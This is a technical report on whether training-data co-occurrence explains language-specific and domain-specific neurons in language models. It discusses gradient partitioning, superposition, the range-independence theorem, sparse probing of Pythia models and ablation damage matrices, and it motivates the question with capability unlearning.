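# Language-specific and domain-specific neurons as a test of whether training-data co-occurrence predicts modularity

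## What is being predicted and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. It contains hundreds of thousands of small units, called neurons, and some of them respond mainly to one language, one programming language or one kind of document. French and Japanese almost never appear in the same web page or book, so they are nearly separate in the text a model learns from. Modularity is the division of a network into parts with separate jobs. Theorists of modularity disagree about whether a model processes French and Japanese with different sets of neurons and, if it does, whether the separation in the data is the reason.

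Developers sometimes want to remove a capability from a model, such as expertise in dangerous viruses, while keeping its other knowledge of biology. If statistics of the training text predicted where in the model a capability is located, a developer could estimate before training how much removing it would damage other capabilities.

Separating knowledge inside a model seems to help with removing it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same English Wikipedia text. They varied only the share of training steps in which a masking procedure steered biology articles into a small reserved group of neurons and attention heads. They then tested all six models with three unlearning methods, which erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. For the same loss of biology, the models with the most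 separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed more than the separation.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of the text matters too. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained existing models further on biographies of invented people. They found that a single fact was harder to erase when it had shared a passage with facts that were meant to stay. This is close to the claim about co-occurrence, but it concerns a few hundred facts learned after pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Wu and colleagues left pretraining itself for future work.

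Developers can also force the separation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to a model for each of four specialised fields, including virology, and directed the updates from each field's text towards that field's module. When they switched off a module, the model performed about as well on that field as if it had never trained on the field's text. They warn that heavily overlapping capabilities may not be separable by any method. Ordinary training doesn't direct updates in this way, so any separation has to come from the data and the learning process.

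### Tokens, neurons and gradient updates

Before text enters a model, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single characters. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) note in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

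A neuron, for present purposes, is one hidden unit in a feed-forward part. Neuron *j* has a vector of incoming weights *w_j* and a vector of outgoing weights *v_j*. When the vector *x* for some token arrives, the neuron computes a single number, its activation:

*a_j = σ(w_j · x)*

Here *σ* is a simple function that turns negative inputs into zero or something close to it. The neuron then adds *a_j v_j* to the layer's output. The activation therefore measures how well the incoming vector matches a pattern, and *v_j* fixes what the match does to the rest of the computation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, call a neuron active when its activation exceeds zero. By their count the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, has about 352,000 neurons. (Many recent models multiply *a_j* by a second weighted sum before it leaves the neuron, and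 papers differ in which of the two values they record.)

To set the weights, the training program takes a batch of passages and computes the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a slight change in each weight. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

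A batch mixes many documents. In a small experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues used batches of 128 passages with 256 tokens each. A French page and a Japanese page can change the same weights in the same step, even though neither contains a word of the other language. Whether they interfere depends on which neurons respond to both. If a neuron's activation is exactly zero for a Japanese token, that token's loss does not change the neuron's weights.

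### Three meanings of "rarely co-occur"

**Document co-occurrence** is how often two languages, fields or skills appear in the same training document. It is low for natural languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that multilingual documents make up about 2% of its pretraining data. A low rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, because any two uncommon things will seldom appear in the same document. Suppose French and Japanese each appear in 3% of documents. By chance alone, about 9 documents in 10,000 would contain both, so only a rate well below that would show that a document containing one language is less likely to contain the other.

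**Token overlap** is how far two kinds of text use the same tokens, whether or not they share documents. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (2026) measures it across eight languages as the share of a 100,000-token vocabulary that two languages have in common. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) varies it directly, comparing pairs of languages under four settings that range from the tokenizer's natural overlap to no overlap. Models with any overlap transferred skills from one language to the other better than models with none.

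For natural languages, the two properties tend to occur together. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on English and Spanish stories with the aim of removing the models' knowledge of Spanish, and noted that the Spanish text had many tokens the English text lacked. If a model trained on separate English and Spanish pages has separate neurons for each language, that alone doesn't show whether the separate pages or the different tokens caused the separation.

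The remaining sense of co-occurrence is **shared computation**, or whether two kinds of text use the same internal operations. This is partly a property of the model, so explaining separate French and Japanese neurons by saying that the two languages are never active in the same computation comes close to restating the result.

Java and C#, two programming languages with similar syntax, are close in some of these senses and separate in others. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a collection of GitHub files, each in a single language, so Java and C# have separate documents there, though some tutorial sites post the same solution in both. The two languages share many tokens, including keywords such as *if*, *for*, *while* and *return*. To compare computation, the researchers took matching snippets of code in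 seven languages and measured how often a snippet's internal representation was closer to its own translation than to any other snippet. In Llama 3.1 8B, a later open model from Meta, C# and Java scored highest, by a small margin.

An account based on documents predicts that Java and C# have separate neurons, while accounts based on tokens or computation predict that they share them. For most of the languages they tested in Llama 3.1, Kargaran and colleagues found neurons whose removal hurt that language clearly more than the others, but the gap was smaller for Java and C#. This result favours tokens or computation over documents, but doesn't show which of those two is responsible.

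The difficulty with Java may be partly due to the method used to select neurons. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports finding Java neurons in the same model with a different method. For Python, removing the neurons selected by that method cut code-generation performance by 82.9%, compared with 7.7% for the method that Kargaran and colleagues used. Chinese and Japanese are a comparable pair among natural languages, since they mostly appear on separate pages but share many characters. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B, the Chinese neurons mostly form a joint cluster with the Japanese ones.

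### Decoding, selectivity and ablation

A capability is localised when it depends on a small set of neurons, so that removing them harms that capability and little else. Papers offer three grades of evidence for this, which are easy to confuse.

Decoding is the weakest measure of specialisation. A researcher records activations and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the language or field of the text from them. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that any neuron specialises. For example, one hypothetical neuron might have an activation of 1.0 on French and 0.8 on Japanese, and another 0.8 on French and 1.0 on Japanese. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first gets +0.2 for French and −0.2 for Japanese, so it always identifies the language correctly, even though both neurons are strongly active on both languages.

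Selectivity asks about neurons one at a time. A selective neuron is active mainly for one language or domain, whatever it does for the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, measure it as a share:

*share of neuron n for domain d = M(d, n) / Σ M(d′, n)*

*M(d, n)* is the neuron's average activation on domain *d*, ignoring sign, and the sum runs over all the domains compared. With two domains, a neuron that responds equally to both has a share of 0.5 for each, and a neuron that responds to only one has a share of 1 for that domain. The two neurons in the example reach only about 0.56. Armstrong and colleagues compare four domains at a time, so an equal response gives a share of 0.25, and they call a neuron strongly selective if its share is above 0.60. Tang and colleagues measure how often a neuron is active instead of how strongly, so the two papers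 can pick different neurons from the same model.

Even a perfectly selective neuron may not matter to the model's performance, because its outgoing weights may be tiny or other neurons may do the same job. Researchers test this by ablation, setting the activations of the chosen neurons to zero and measuring how much performance drops. *CRANE* (2026) counts neurons as language-specific only if intervening on them harms performance in the target language more than in others. Most of the literature uses the term more loosely. In this report, "language-specific" and "domain-specific" mean only that a neuron is selective, and whether performance depends on it is a separate finding.

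### How to read a damage matrix

Suppose a researcher has picked out a French-selective set and a Japanese-selective set of equal size in some model. She zeroes each set in turn, and also a random set of the same size, and measures the loss on French text and on Japanese text. The numbers are invented:

| Neurons set to zero | Loss on French | Loss on Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 2.5 |
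| Random set | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| French-selective set | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Japanese-selective set | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Removing any neurons at all does some harm, here 0.2 in each language. The damage that belongs to a particular set is the loss with that set removed minus the loss with the random set removed. Those differences make up the damage matrix, in which rows are the ablated sets and columns are the languages that suffer:

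| Ablated set | Damage to French | Damage to Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French-selective | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Japanese-selective | 0.1 | 1.8 |

The large numbers lie on the diagonal, which indicates localisation. An increase of 1.4 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct French token about a quarter of the probability it would have given with the random set removed (since *e*^1.4 ≈ 4). Without the random baseline, removing the Japanese set would have seemed to add 0.3 to the French loss, but two thirds of that comes from removing neurons of any sort.

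The baseline is fairly easy to beat, though. Some selection methods favour neurons that are often active, while a random set of the same size will contain many that are rarely active. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from how often the neurons are active.

Comparisons down a column are also safer than comparisons along a row. Within the French column, for example, the text stays fixed and only the ablated set changes. Along a row, the language changes, and tokenizers split some languages into more tokens per sentence than others, so a loss of 1.4 per token in French is not the same amount of damage as a loss of 1.4 per token in Japanese.

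Real matrices are often lopsided. If the lower row of the example had read 1.5 and 1.8, ablating the French set would still damage only French, but the Japanese set would evidently include neurons that French also needs. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports something like this for Chinese and English in 17 models. Ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but only five models showed selective damage in both directions. The neurons were chosen by a score that multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and a different score could change which language looks localised and how cleanly.

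## What theories of modularity predict for things that rarely appear together

French and Japanese rarely appear together in training text, and theories of modularity make conflicting predictions about such pairs. According to one theory, separate text trains separate neurons. According to another, two things that never occur together are the best candidates for sharing a neuron, because they can't interfere with each other. According to a third, which comes partly from neuroscience, how often two things occur together matters much less than which combinations of their values ever occur.

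### Partitioned updates

Armstrong and colleagues put the case for separate neurons in terms of gradients. English, Spanish, Chinese and program code use largely different tokens. An update computed on Chinese text therefore moves weights that help with Chinese and leaves most of the weights that English uses where they were. Over billions of tokens, these small pushes add up to a population of neurons for Chinese. Biology and physics questions both come in English, with similar sentence structure and vocabulary, so their gradients move much the same weights and no separate population forms. (Armstrong and colleagues call this the "granularity principle".)

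For this argument to work, the separation in the text has to carry over to the weight updates, and the updates have to keep diverging until each language has neurons of its own. The gradient for a single neuron shows what the carrying over requires. Keep *w*, *v* and *a* for its incoming weights, outgoing weights and activation, and let *σ* be a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. When the neuron is active on a token,

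*gradient for w = (v · g) x*

*gradient for v = a g*

and when it is silent, both are zero. Two updates leave each other alone if the dot product of their gradients is zero. For a French token F and a Japanese token J that both activate the neuron, the dot products are

*overlap for w = (v · g_F)(v · g_J)(x_F · x_J)*

*overlap for v = a_F a_J (g_F · g_J)*

So the updates don't interfere if the neuron is inactive on one of the tokens, or if the incoming vectors are perpendicular and the two tokens require unrelated changes to the output. These formulas don't depend on which document a token came from, so whether the French and the Japanese came from the same page matters only through attention, which can carry information from one to the other within a page.

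Different tokens do help keep the updates separate in the lowest layer. Token vectors start out random, and random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so *x_F · x_J* begins close to zero. In higher layers, *x* depends on what the lower layers have computed. If those layers turn the French and Japanese words for "dog" into similar vectors, the updates can overlap even if the two words never share a page or a token.

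The neurons don't start out sorted by language either. A neuron with random incoming weights is active on half of all inputs and has a one-in-four chance of being active on both of two perpendicular inputs. So early in training, about half of the neurons that learn from a given French token also learn from a given Japanese one. To produce language-specific neurons, training has to reduce this overlap. Armstrong and colleagues argue that repetition over billions of tokens does this, but repetition could equally entrench a neuron that was useful for both languages.

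*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) gives some support to the token-based version of the account. In one of its tasks, a network had to do the same addition twice, with separate inputs and outputs each time. It could have reused one set of weights for both sums. Across the paper's experiments, tasks shared weights mostly when they shared inputs and outputs, and similarity between the tasks mattered less. The networks ended up with redundant copies of the same computation. French and Japanese resemble the two sums because they need many of the same operations but have different input and output tokens.

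Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, come closer to a proof. They consider a text in which several segments each carry evidence about one hidden variable, and they assume that the gradients for any two pieces of evidence have a cosine of at most *ε* in absolute value (the cosine measures how far two vectors point the same way). An update from one piece of evidence then disturbs the weights that mainly serve another by an amount proportional to *ε*, and training favours specialised circuits as *ε* shrinks. But they assume the low overlap between gradients that the argument about French and Japanese has to establish. The pieces of evidence are also in the same text, so their theorem is about specialisation between things that do occur together.

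A small experiment shows that specialisation doesn't need separate data. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes a network with three hidden layers that learned five arithmetic rules at once: *a + b*, *ab*, *a²*, *b²* and *a(a + b)*. Groups of weights specialised even though every training example required all five answers, each in its own block of outputs. With only the weights selected for a single rule, the network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others.

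The gradient formulas don't guarantee that separate data is sufficient for modularity. *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks gradients to impose the split that the partitioned-updates account predicts will arise by itself.

### Superposition

Interpretability researchers often describe a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is a French verb", that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how this is possible by training tiny networks to squeeze *n* features into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover them:

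*h = W x*

*x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)*

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. More than *m* directions can't all be perpendicular in *m* dimensions, so an active feature makes some of the others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference, and they call representing more than *m* features in *m* dimensions superposition.

Interference between two features does no harm if they are never active together. Suppose a network represents a French feature and a Japanese feature in a single dimension, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. When only the French feature is active, *h* = 1. The French output is 1, and the ReLU changes the Japanese output from −1 to 0. When only the Japanese feature is active, *h* = −1, so the Japanese output is 1 and the French output is 0. The network recovers the active feature exactly in both cases. But if both features are active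 at once, *h* = 0 and the network loses both.

Trained networks learn this arrangement. With two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks put features that never occurred together in opposite directions and features that always occurred together at right angles. When there wasn't enough room for right angles, they placed co-occurring features side by side, and when there was even less room, they merged them into one direction.

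In the larger run most relevant to languages, Elhage and colleagues gave a network ten dimensions for 20 features, split into two bundles of ten that always occurred together within a bundle. The network made the directions within each bundle nearly perpendicular, so each bundle took up all ten dimensions and the two had to share them. If the bundles stand for the words and grammar of French and of Japanese, both languages use all the same dimensions, whereas the partitioned-updates account predicts that they use separate ones.

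The inference from dimensions to neurons is less secure. Rotating *W* doesn't change what these networks do, so no particular direction counts as a neuron. A ReLU neuron also can't output −1, so it can't represent French at one end and Japanese at the other.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a version with a ReLU in the hidden layer, which had five neurons for ten features. When each feature was active in at least half of the examples, every neuron represented a single feature. When each was active in 5–8% of examples, every neuron represented several features, and at 4% or less each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons (five neurons make ten pairs). Two independent features that are each active in 4% of examples coincide in only 0.16% of them, so in this experiment rare co-occurrence was accompanied by shared neurons. But these features were rare and independent, whereas French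 and Japanese exclude each other. The experiments on mutually exclusive features used the networks without a ReLU in the hidden layer.

Superposition also allows features to share neurons without requiring it. Sharing can cause interference, so a network with neurons to spare gains nothing from it. In another experiment, with 100 features and 40 neurons, the features that mattered most to the loss tended to have dedicated neurons, while less important ones shared. A language that makes up much of the training text might likewise get dedicated neurons even though it could safely share them.

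More recent work complicates the account of things that do occur together, because it found that interference between correlated features can help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each short stretch of Wikipedia. The networks represented "December" and "Christmas" in similar directions, so the presence of one word helped them recover the other. With only 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

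Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. If every word keeps its own full-length direction and the ReLU removes the interference, the sum of the squared weights grows with the number of words. If the network stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum grows with the number of dimensions, which is far smaller. In a corpus of French and Japanese, the words would presumably cluster by language, since French words appear with other French words. That looks more like a partition than like two bundles spread over the same space. However, the clusters are made of directions, and a direction can run across many neurons.

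### Range independence

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when each neuron should depend on a single underlying variable and when it should depend on several. They call the first arrangement a modular representation, and the second is what neuroscientists know as mixed selectivity. Their basic model is a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes some variables *s* in neurons *z* and then reads them back without error:

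*z = W_in s + b_in*

*s = W_out z + b_out*

*z ≥ 0*

Among the codes that satisfy these conditions, they look for the one with the least energy, defined as the average squared activity of the neurons plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights.

Since activity can't be negative, each neuron needs a bias large enough to raise its lowest value to zero, and a larger bias means more activity. Compare a neuron that adds two uncorrelated variables with two neurons that carry one each. If both variables reach their minimum at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a bias of *b₁ + b₂*. Because (*b₁ + b₂*)² is more than *b₁² + b₂²*, the separate neurons have lower total squared activity. If the variables never reach their minimum together, the mixed neuron needs a smaller bias and may have the lower total.

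Their Theorem 2.1 turns this into an exact test. Write *s̄* for a variable minus its average, choose the sign of each variable so that its minimum is no further from the average than its maximum, and write ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the data. For two variables, the best code is modular if and only if

*(min[w₁s̄₁ + w₂s̄₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ > (w₁ min s̄₁)² + (w₂ min s̄₂)²*

for every choice of non-zero weights *w₁* and *w₂*. The left side is the activity cost of a neuron that mixes the variables in those proportions, and the right side is the cost of splitting it in two, after removing the terms that both have in common. If the inequality fails for even one choice of weights, the best code contains some mixed neurons. The answer doesn't depend on *λ*.

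In the simpler case covered by Corollary 2.3, the best code is modular if the extreme values of the variables occur in every combination. This condition, called range independence, is much weaker than statistical independence. Two variables can be strongly correlated and still meet it, as long as every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea in networks the theorem doesn't strictly cover. In one task, a network saw a grid of 81 pixels with one pixel lit and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When the training data included every combination, the 25 hidden neurons divided into a group for the region and a group for the position. The researchers then removed combinations from one corner of the two variables' joint range. Removing one combination made no difference, but removing more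 produced neurons that encoded both variables. Removing combinations along the diagonals left the groups separate. Duplicating examples to correlate the two variables disrupted the separation less than removing a corner that created the same statistical dependence. Autoencoders trained on simple variables and on images showed the same pattern.

Another of their networks had to track its own position in a room and its displacement from a reward. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in the rest. The neurons for position and for reward stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, and they mixed only when every room was of that kind. A minority of rooms with randomly placed rewards was enough to preserve modularity, because it kept all the combinations of position and displacement in the data.

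### Languages as on/off variables

The following calculations apply the theorem to languages, which Dorrell and colleagues do not do, and the percentages are invented. Let *s₁* be 1 for a passage that contains French and 0 otherwise, and let *s₂* do the same for Japanese.

Suppose first that French and Japanese each appear in 20% of passages, independently of each other. Subtracting the average turns the values 0 and 1 into −0.2 and 0.8. For weights (1, 1), the lowest value of the sum is −0.4, which squares to 0.16, and the correlation term is zero. The right side is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the inequality holds. Because all four combinations occur in the data, it also holds for all other weights by Corollary 2.3, so the two languages get separate neurons.

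If each language still appears in 20% of passages but the two never appear together, the average of *s̄₁s̄₂* becomes 0 − 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, so the correlation term is −0.08 and the left side drops to 0.08. Sharing a neuron and using separate ones are then equally efficient, because two separate neurons, each active in 20% of passages, are active as often in total as one shared neuron active in 40%.

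The tie applies only to activity. Dorrell and colleagues also prove that, for codes of a given size, the weight penalty is smallest when different variables have perpendicular codes. A neuron that responds positively to both French and Japanese keeps their codes from being perpendicular, so the weight penalty would break the tie in favour of separate neurons.

The result reverses when each language is present 45% of the time and the two never appear together. Each variable then takes the value −0.45 or 0.55, and the average of *s̄₁s̄₂* is −0.2025. With weights (−1, −1), the lowest value of −*s̄₁* − *s̄₂* is −0.1, which occurs whenever one language is present. The left side of the inequality is therefore 0.01 − 0.405 = −0.395, and the right side is 0.405. The inequality fails, so the best code mixes the variables.

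| Languages in the data | Weights | Left side | Right side | Lower activity cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two at 20%, independent | (1, 1) | 0.16 | 0.08 | Separate |
| Two at 20%, never together | (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.08 | Tie |
| Two at 20%, never together | (−1, −1) | 0.28 | 0.08 | Separate |
| Two at 45%, never together | (−1, −1) | −0.395 | 0.405 | Mixed |
| Three at 20%, never together | (−1, −1, −1) | −0.08 | 0.12 | Mixed |

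For two languages that never appear together, the prediction switches when they make up half of the data between them. The last row uses the three-variable version of the inequality and shows that adding a third language can change the prediction. French and Japanese are as rare and as separate as before, but the theorem now predicts some mixed neurons.

A mixed neuron of this kind can look specific to one language rather than shared. When French and Japanese each appear in 45% of passages, the winning neuron computes 1 − *s₁* − *s₂*, so it is active only in the 10% of passages that contain neither. If those passages are all in Arabic, a researcher who measured selectivity would label it an Arabic neuron. Dorrell and colleagues warn of a similar problem in brain experiments. In a simulation of three objects with correlated positions, each neuron tracked a single object, but the neurons for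 the third object looked mixed to an observer who knew of only the other two.

A feed-forward neuron processes one token at a time, and a token is hardly ever in two languages at once, so French and Japanese would seldom coincide for that neuron even on a bilingual page. Adding bilingual pages to the training data would provide the missing cases, in which both languages are present, only if the relevant variable were something like "French has appeared recently", which attention could supply.

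### Which language, and what content

One can describe the same corpus with different variables. Let *s₁* be 1 for French text and 0 for Japanese, and *s₂* be 1 for text about sumo and 0 for text about cooking. If all four combinations occur, the two variables are range independent, and the best code has some neurons for the language and others for the topic. The topic neurons then encode the topic in both languages, even though no page contains both.

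Suppose instead that nobody writes about sumo in French, and that the three remaining combinations are equally common. French and sumo each make up a third of the text and never appear together. With weights (−1, −1), the left side of the inequality is about −0.11 and the right side is about 0.22, so confining a topic to one language makes it optimal for a neuron to mix language and topic. The resulting neuron is active only for Japanese text about cooking.

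The missing combination doesn't always prevent separate neurons. If French and sumo each made up only 20% of the text, the sums would be the same as for two languages at 20%. They would tie at 0.08, and the prediction would again be separate neurons.

So the prediction depends on which variables one chooses. With a variable for each language, the theorem can predict separate French and Japanese neurons or a neuron for everything else. With variables for language and content, it predicts neurons for content that both languages use. Neither the low co-occurrence of French and Japanese pages nor anything else in the training text shows which set of variables the model has to encode.

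There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the theorem to a language model. It identifies the best code for a linear autoencoder, whereas a language model has many nonlinear layers, predicts the next token and may not reach the best code. Language also isn't a scalar variable, which a single number can describe. A choice among 30 languages needs several numbers, and so does the content of a sentence. Dorrell and colleagues extend the corollary to such variables: if every combination occurs, neurons for language and neurons for content should separate. However, they don't have the exact boundary between modular and mixed codes in that case, and the result doesn't specify how languages are divided among the language neurons.

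The energy penalty is perhaps the larger gap. Dorrell and colleagues point out that ReLUs and weight decay are common counterparts of their constraints on negative activity and on weights. They offer no counterpart for the energy penalty on activity, which determines whether codes in their model are modular or mixed. When they trained the pixel network without the constraints, its neurons mixed region and position even though the data included every combination.

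The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, so a combination matters however rarely it occurs. In one test, the data consisted of the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 1%. The network learned a modular code when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty it reconstructed the rare corner imperfectly and mixed the variables. A handful of French pages about sumo might therefore make no difference in practice to whether a model separates language from topic.

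### Where the accounts disagree

The partitioned-updates account has two versions, one based on documents and one based on tokens. Academic subjects such as biology and law can help distinguish them, because they mostly appear in separate documents but share most of their tokens. The document version predicts separate neurons for the two subjects, while the token version predicts shared ones. Related languages such as Java and C# also allow this test, but distant languages such as French and Japanese don't, because both versions predict separate neurons for them.

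A cloned language is a copy of an existing language with the same grammar and meanings but no shared tokens. Every sentence can occur in both copies, so the training data can include every combination of language and content. The token version of partitioned updates predicts a separate set of neurons for each copy, while range independence predicts that the copies share their content neurons.

The table shows what each account predicts for each of these cases. The entries for superposition assume that neurons are scarce, and the entries in the row for on/off variables assume that the languages or subjects never appear together.

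| Account | Distant languages | Related languages | Academic subjects | Cloned languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partitioned updates, from separate documents | Separate neurons | Separate neurons | Separate neurons for subjects that seldom share a document | Separate neurons if no document contains both |
| Partitioned updates, from separate tokens | Separate neurons | Partly shared neurons | Shared neurons | Separate neurons |
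| Superposition | Shared neurons possible at little cost | Same as for distant languages | Shared neurons possible for subjects that seldom meet | Shared neurons possible at little cost |
| Range independence, on/off variables | Separate neurons if the languages cover less than half of the data; otherwise some mixing | Same rule | Same rule | Same rule |
| Range independence, language or subject against content | Language neurons apart from content neurons, except for topics found in one language | Same as for distant languages | Subject and content mixed where content belongs to one subject | Content neurons shared by both copies, with other neurons for which copy it is |

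## Neurons for French, Go code and patents

Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to search for neurons selective for natural languages, programming languages and sources of text, and found some of each. Patents and court opinions seldom appear in the same document but share many tokens, and the same is true of Java and C#. These pairs can therefore help distinguish the document version of partitioned updates from the token version.

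### Sparse probing

A sparse probe can use only *k* of a layer's neurons, whereas an ordinary probe can use them all. When *k* = 1, the sparse probe must distinguish French from other languages using a single neuron's activation.

Gurnee and colleagues applied sparse probes to seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The research group EleutherAI trained all seven on the same text in the same order, using a public collection called the Pile. The test passages, each 512 tokens long, also came from the Pile.

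| Kind of text | Source | Passages | Categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural languages | Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament | 28,084 | Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Swedish |
| Programming languages | Files from GitHub | 5,397 | C, C++, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, XML |
| Sources of text | Nine subsets of the Pile | 8,413 | Court opinions, Enron emails, GitHub, Hacker News, medical abstracts, scientific preprints, Stack Exchange, US patents, Wikipedia |

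To find French neurons in one layer of a model, the researchers took these steps:

1. Run every passage through the model and record each neuron's activation at each token.
2. Average each neuron's activations over the passage.
3. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose averages differ most between French passages and the rest.
4. Choose *k* of these and fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of their activations into a probability that the passage is French.
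5. Test the classifier on new passages.

They scored each classifier with

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of passages classified as French that are French, and recall is the share of French passages that the classifier finds. A neuron that was active on every French passage and on equally many others would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Across all features in the study, which included grammar and facts about people, the best neuron for each feature had an average F1 of about 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a neuron picked at random.

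Because of the averaging in step 2, a neuron that is active only on French nouns could be mistaken for a French neuron. For the most promising neurons, the researchers therefore recorded the activation on every token of a larger body of text and compared each neuron's activation on the same token in different contexts.

The labels for code were less reliable than those for natural languages. A program guessed the language of each GitHub file, and the researchers kept only the files it labelled with more than 90% confidence. They skipped the first 50 tokens, which often contain licences and other boilerplate. The probes did worst on HTML and XML, whose files can contain a lot of plain text.

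### One neuron for a whole context

The search found neurons that were active on nearly all tokens in one context and on few tokens elsewhere. One was active on French and another on documents from the US patent office. A neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on the word *return* in Go but not in the other programming languages.

The token version of partitioned updates does not easily explain the Go neuron. Most of the nine languages use the keyword *return*, so a neuron that responded to the token alone would be active in all of them. Attention must have added evidence about the language from earlier in the file before the vector for *return* reaches this neuron. The same token can therefore produce quite different incoming vectors in different contexts. The patent neuron raises a similar difficulty, since patents use ordinary English tokens. But these are single neurons, much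 less than the separate population that the partitioned-updates account predicts.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the importance of such neurons by setting one at a time to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% and barely affected other contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so the same function could be spread across more of them. The kind of text may also affect the comparison, because the additional language neurons the researchers present come from the smallest model and the additional text-source neurons come from the largest.

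Most neurons that can identify a language turn out not to matter much on their own. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed German neurons through the training of the 70-million-parameter model. At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. That is nearly 2% of the model's neurons. Most of them soon lost this ability, and removing them one by one had no noticeable effect on the loss. (Neurons that back each other up could also produce this result.)

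One German neuron did matter to the finished model, whose loss on German text rose by more than 10% when Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English text. Part of the increase was direct, because the neuron's outgoing weights raise the probability of common German tokens. The rest came through neurons in later layers that complete common German sequences only when the German neuron is active.

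The model came to depend on this neuron gradually. Early in training, its activation already separated German from English well, but ablating it raised the loss by only 0.4%. The number of good German detectors peaked early and then fell, while the model's dependence on this one grew. This doesn't look much like small updates steadily accumulating into a population of German neurons.

### Exceptions and the problem of proof

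Gurnee and colleagues report two kinds of exception. The French neuron is also active on French names and words strongly associated with France when they appear in text in other languages. Many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments, which are notes that programmers write for human readers.

These neurons fire on code but not on comments, even though the two constantly appear in the same files. So frequent co-occurrence in documents doesn't prevent a neuron from being selective.

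Gurnee and colleagues warn that proving a neuron responds to only one thing is extremely difficult. For a French neuron, a proof would need an exact definition of French and a search through billions of tokens for exceptions. A random sample could easily miss a rare second meaning. In one of their examples, a neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings inside the papers, which rarely appeared in a random sample of non-title tokens.

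For the same reason, an apparent French neuron doesn't refute the superposition account. Under that account, French could share the neuron with a rare feature that never occurs in French text, and rare features are the most likely to go unnoticed.

### Compound words that share neurons

The same study found many neurons shared by features that never occur together. The researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. In the early layers, they found many neurons that distinguished a compound from phrases containing just one of its words. On a wider range of text, these neurons also activated on many kinds of unrelated phrases. The model can still identify "social security" by combining several of them. The summed activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything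 else the researchers observed.

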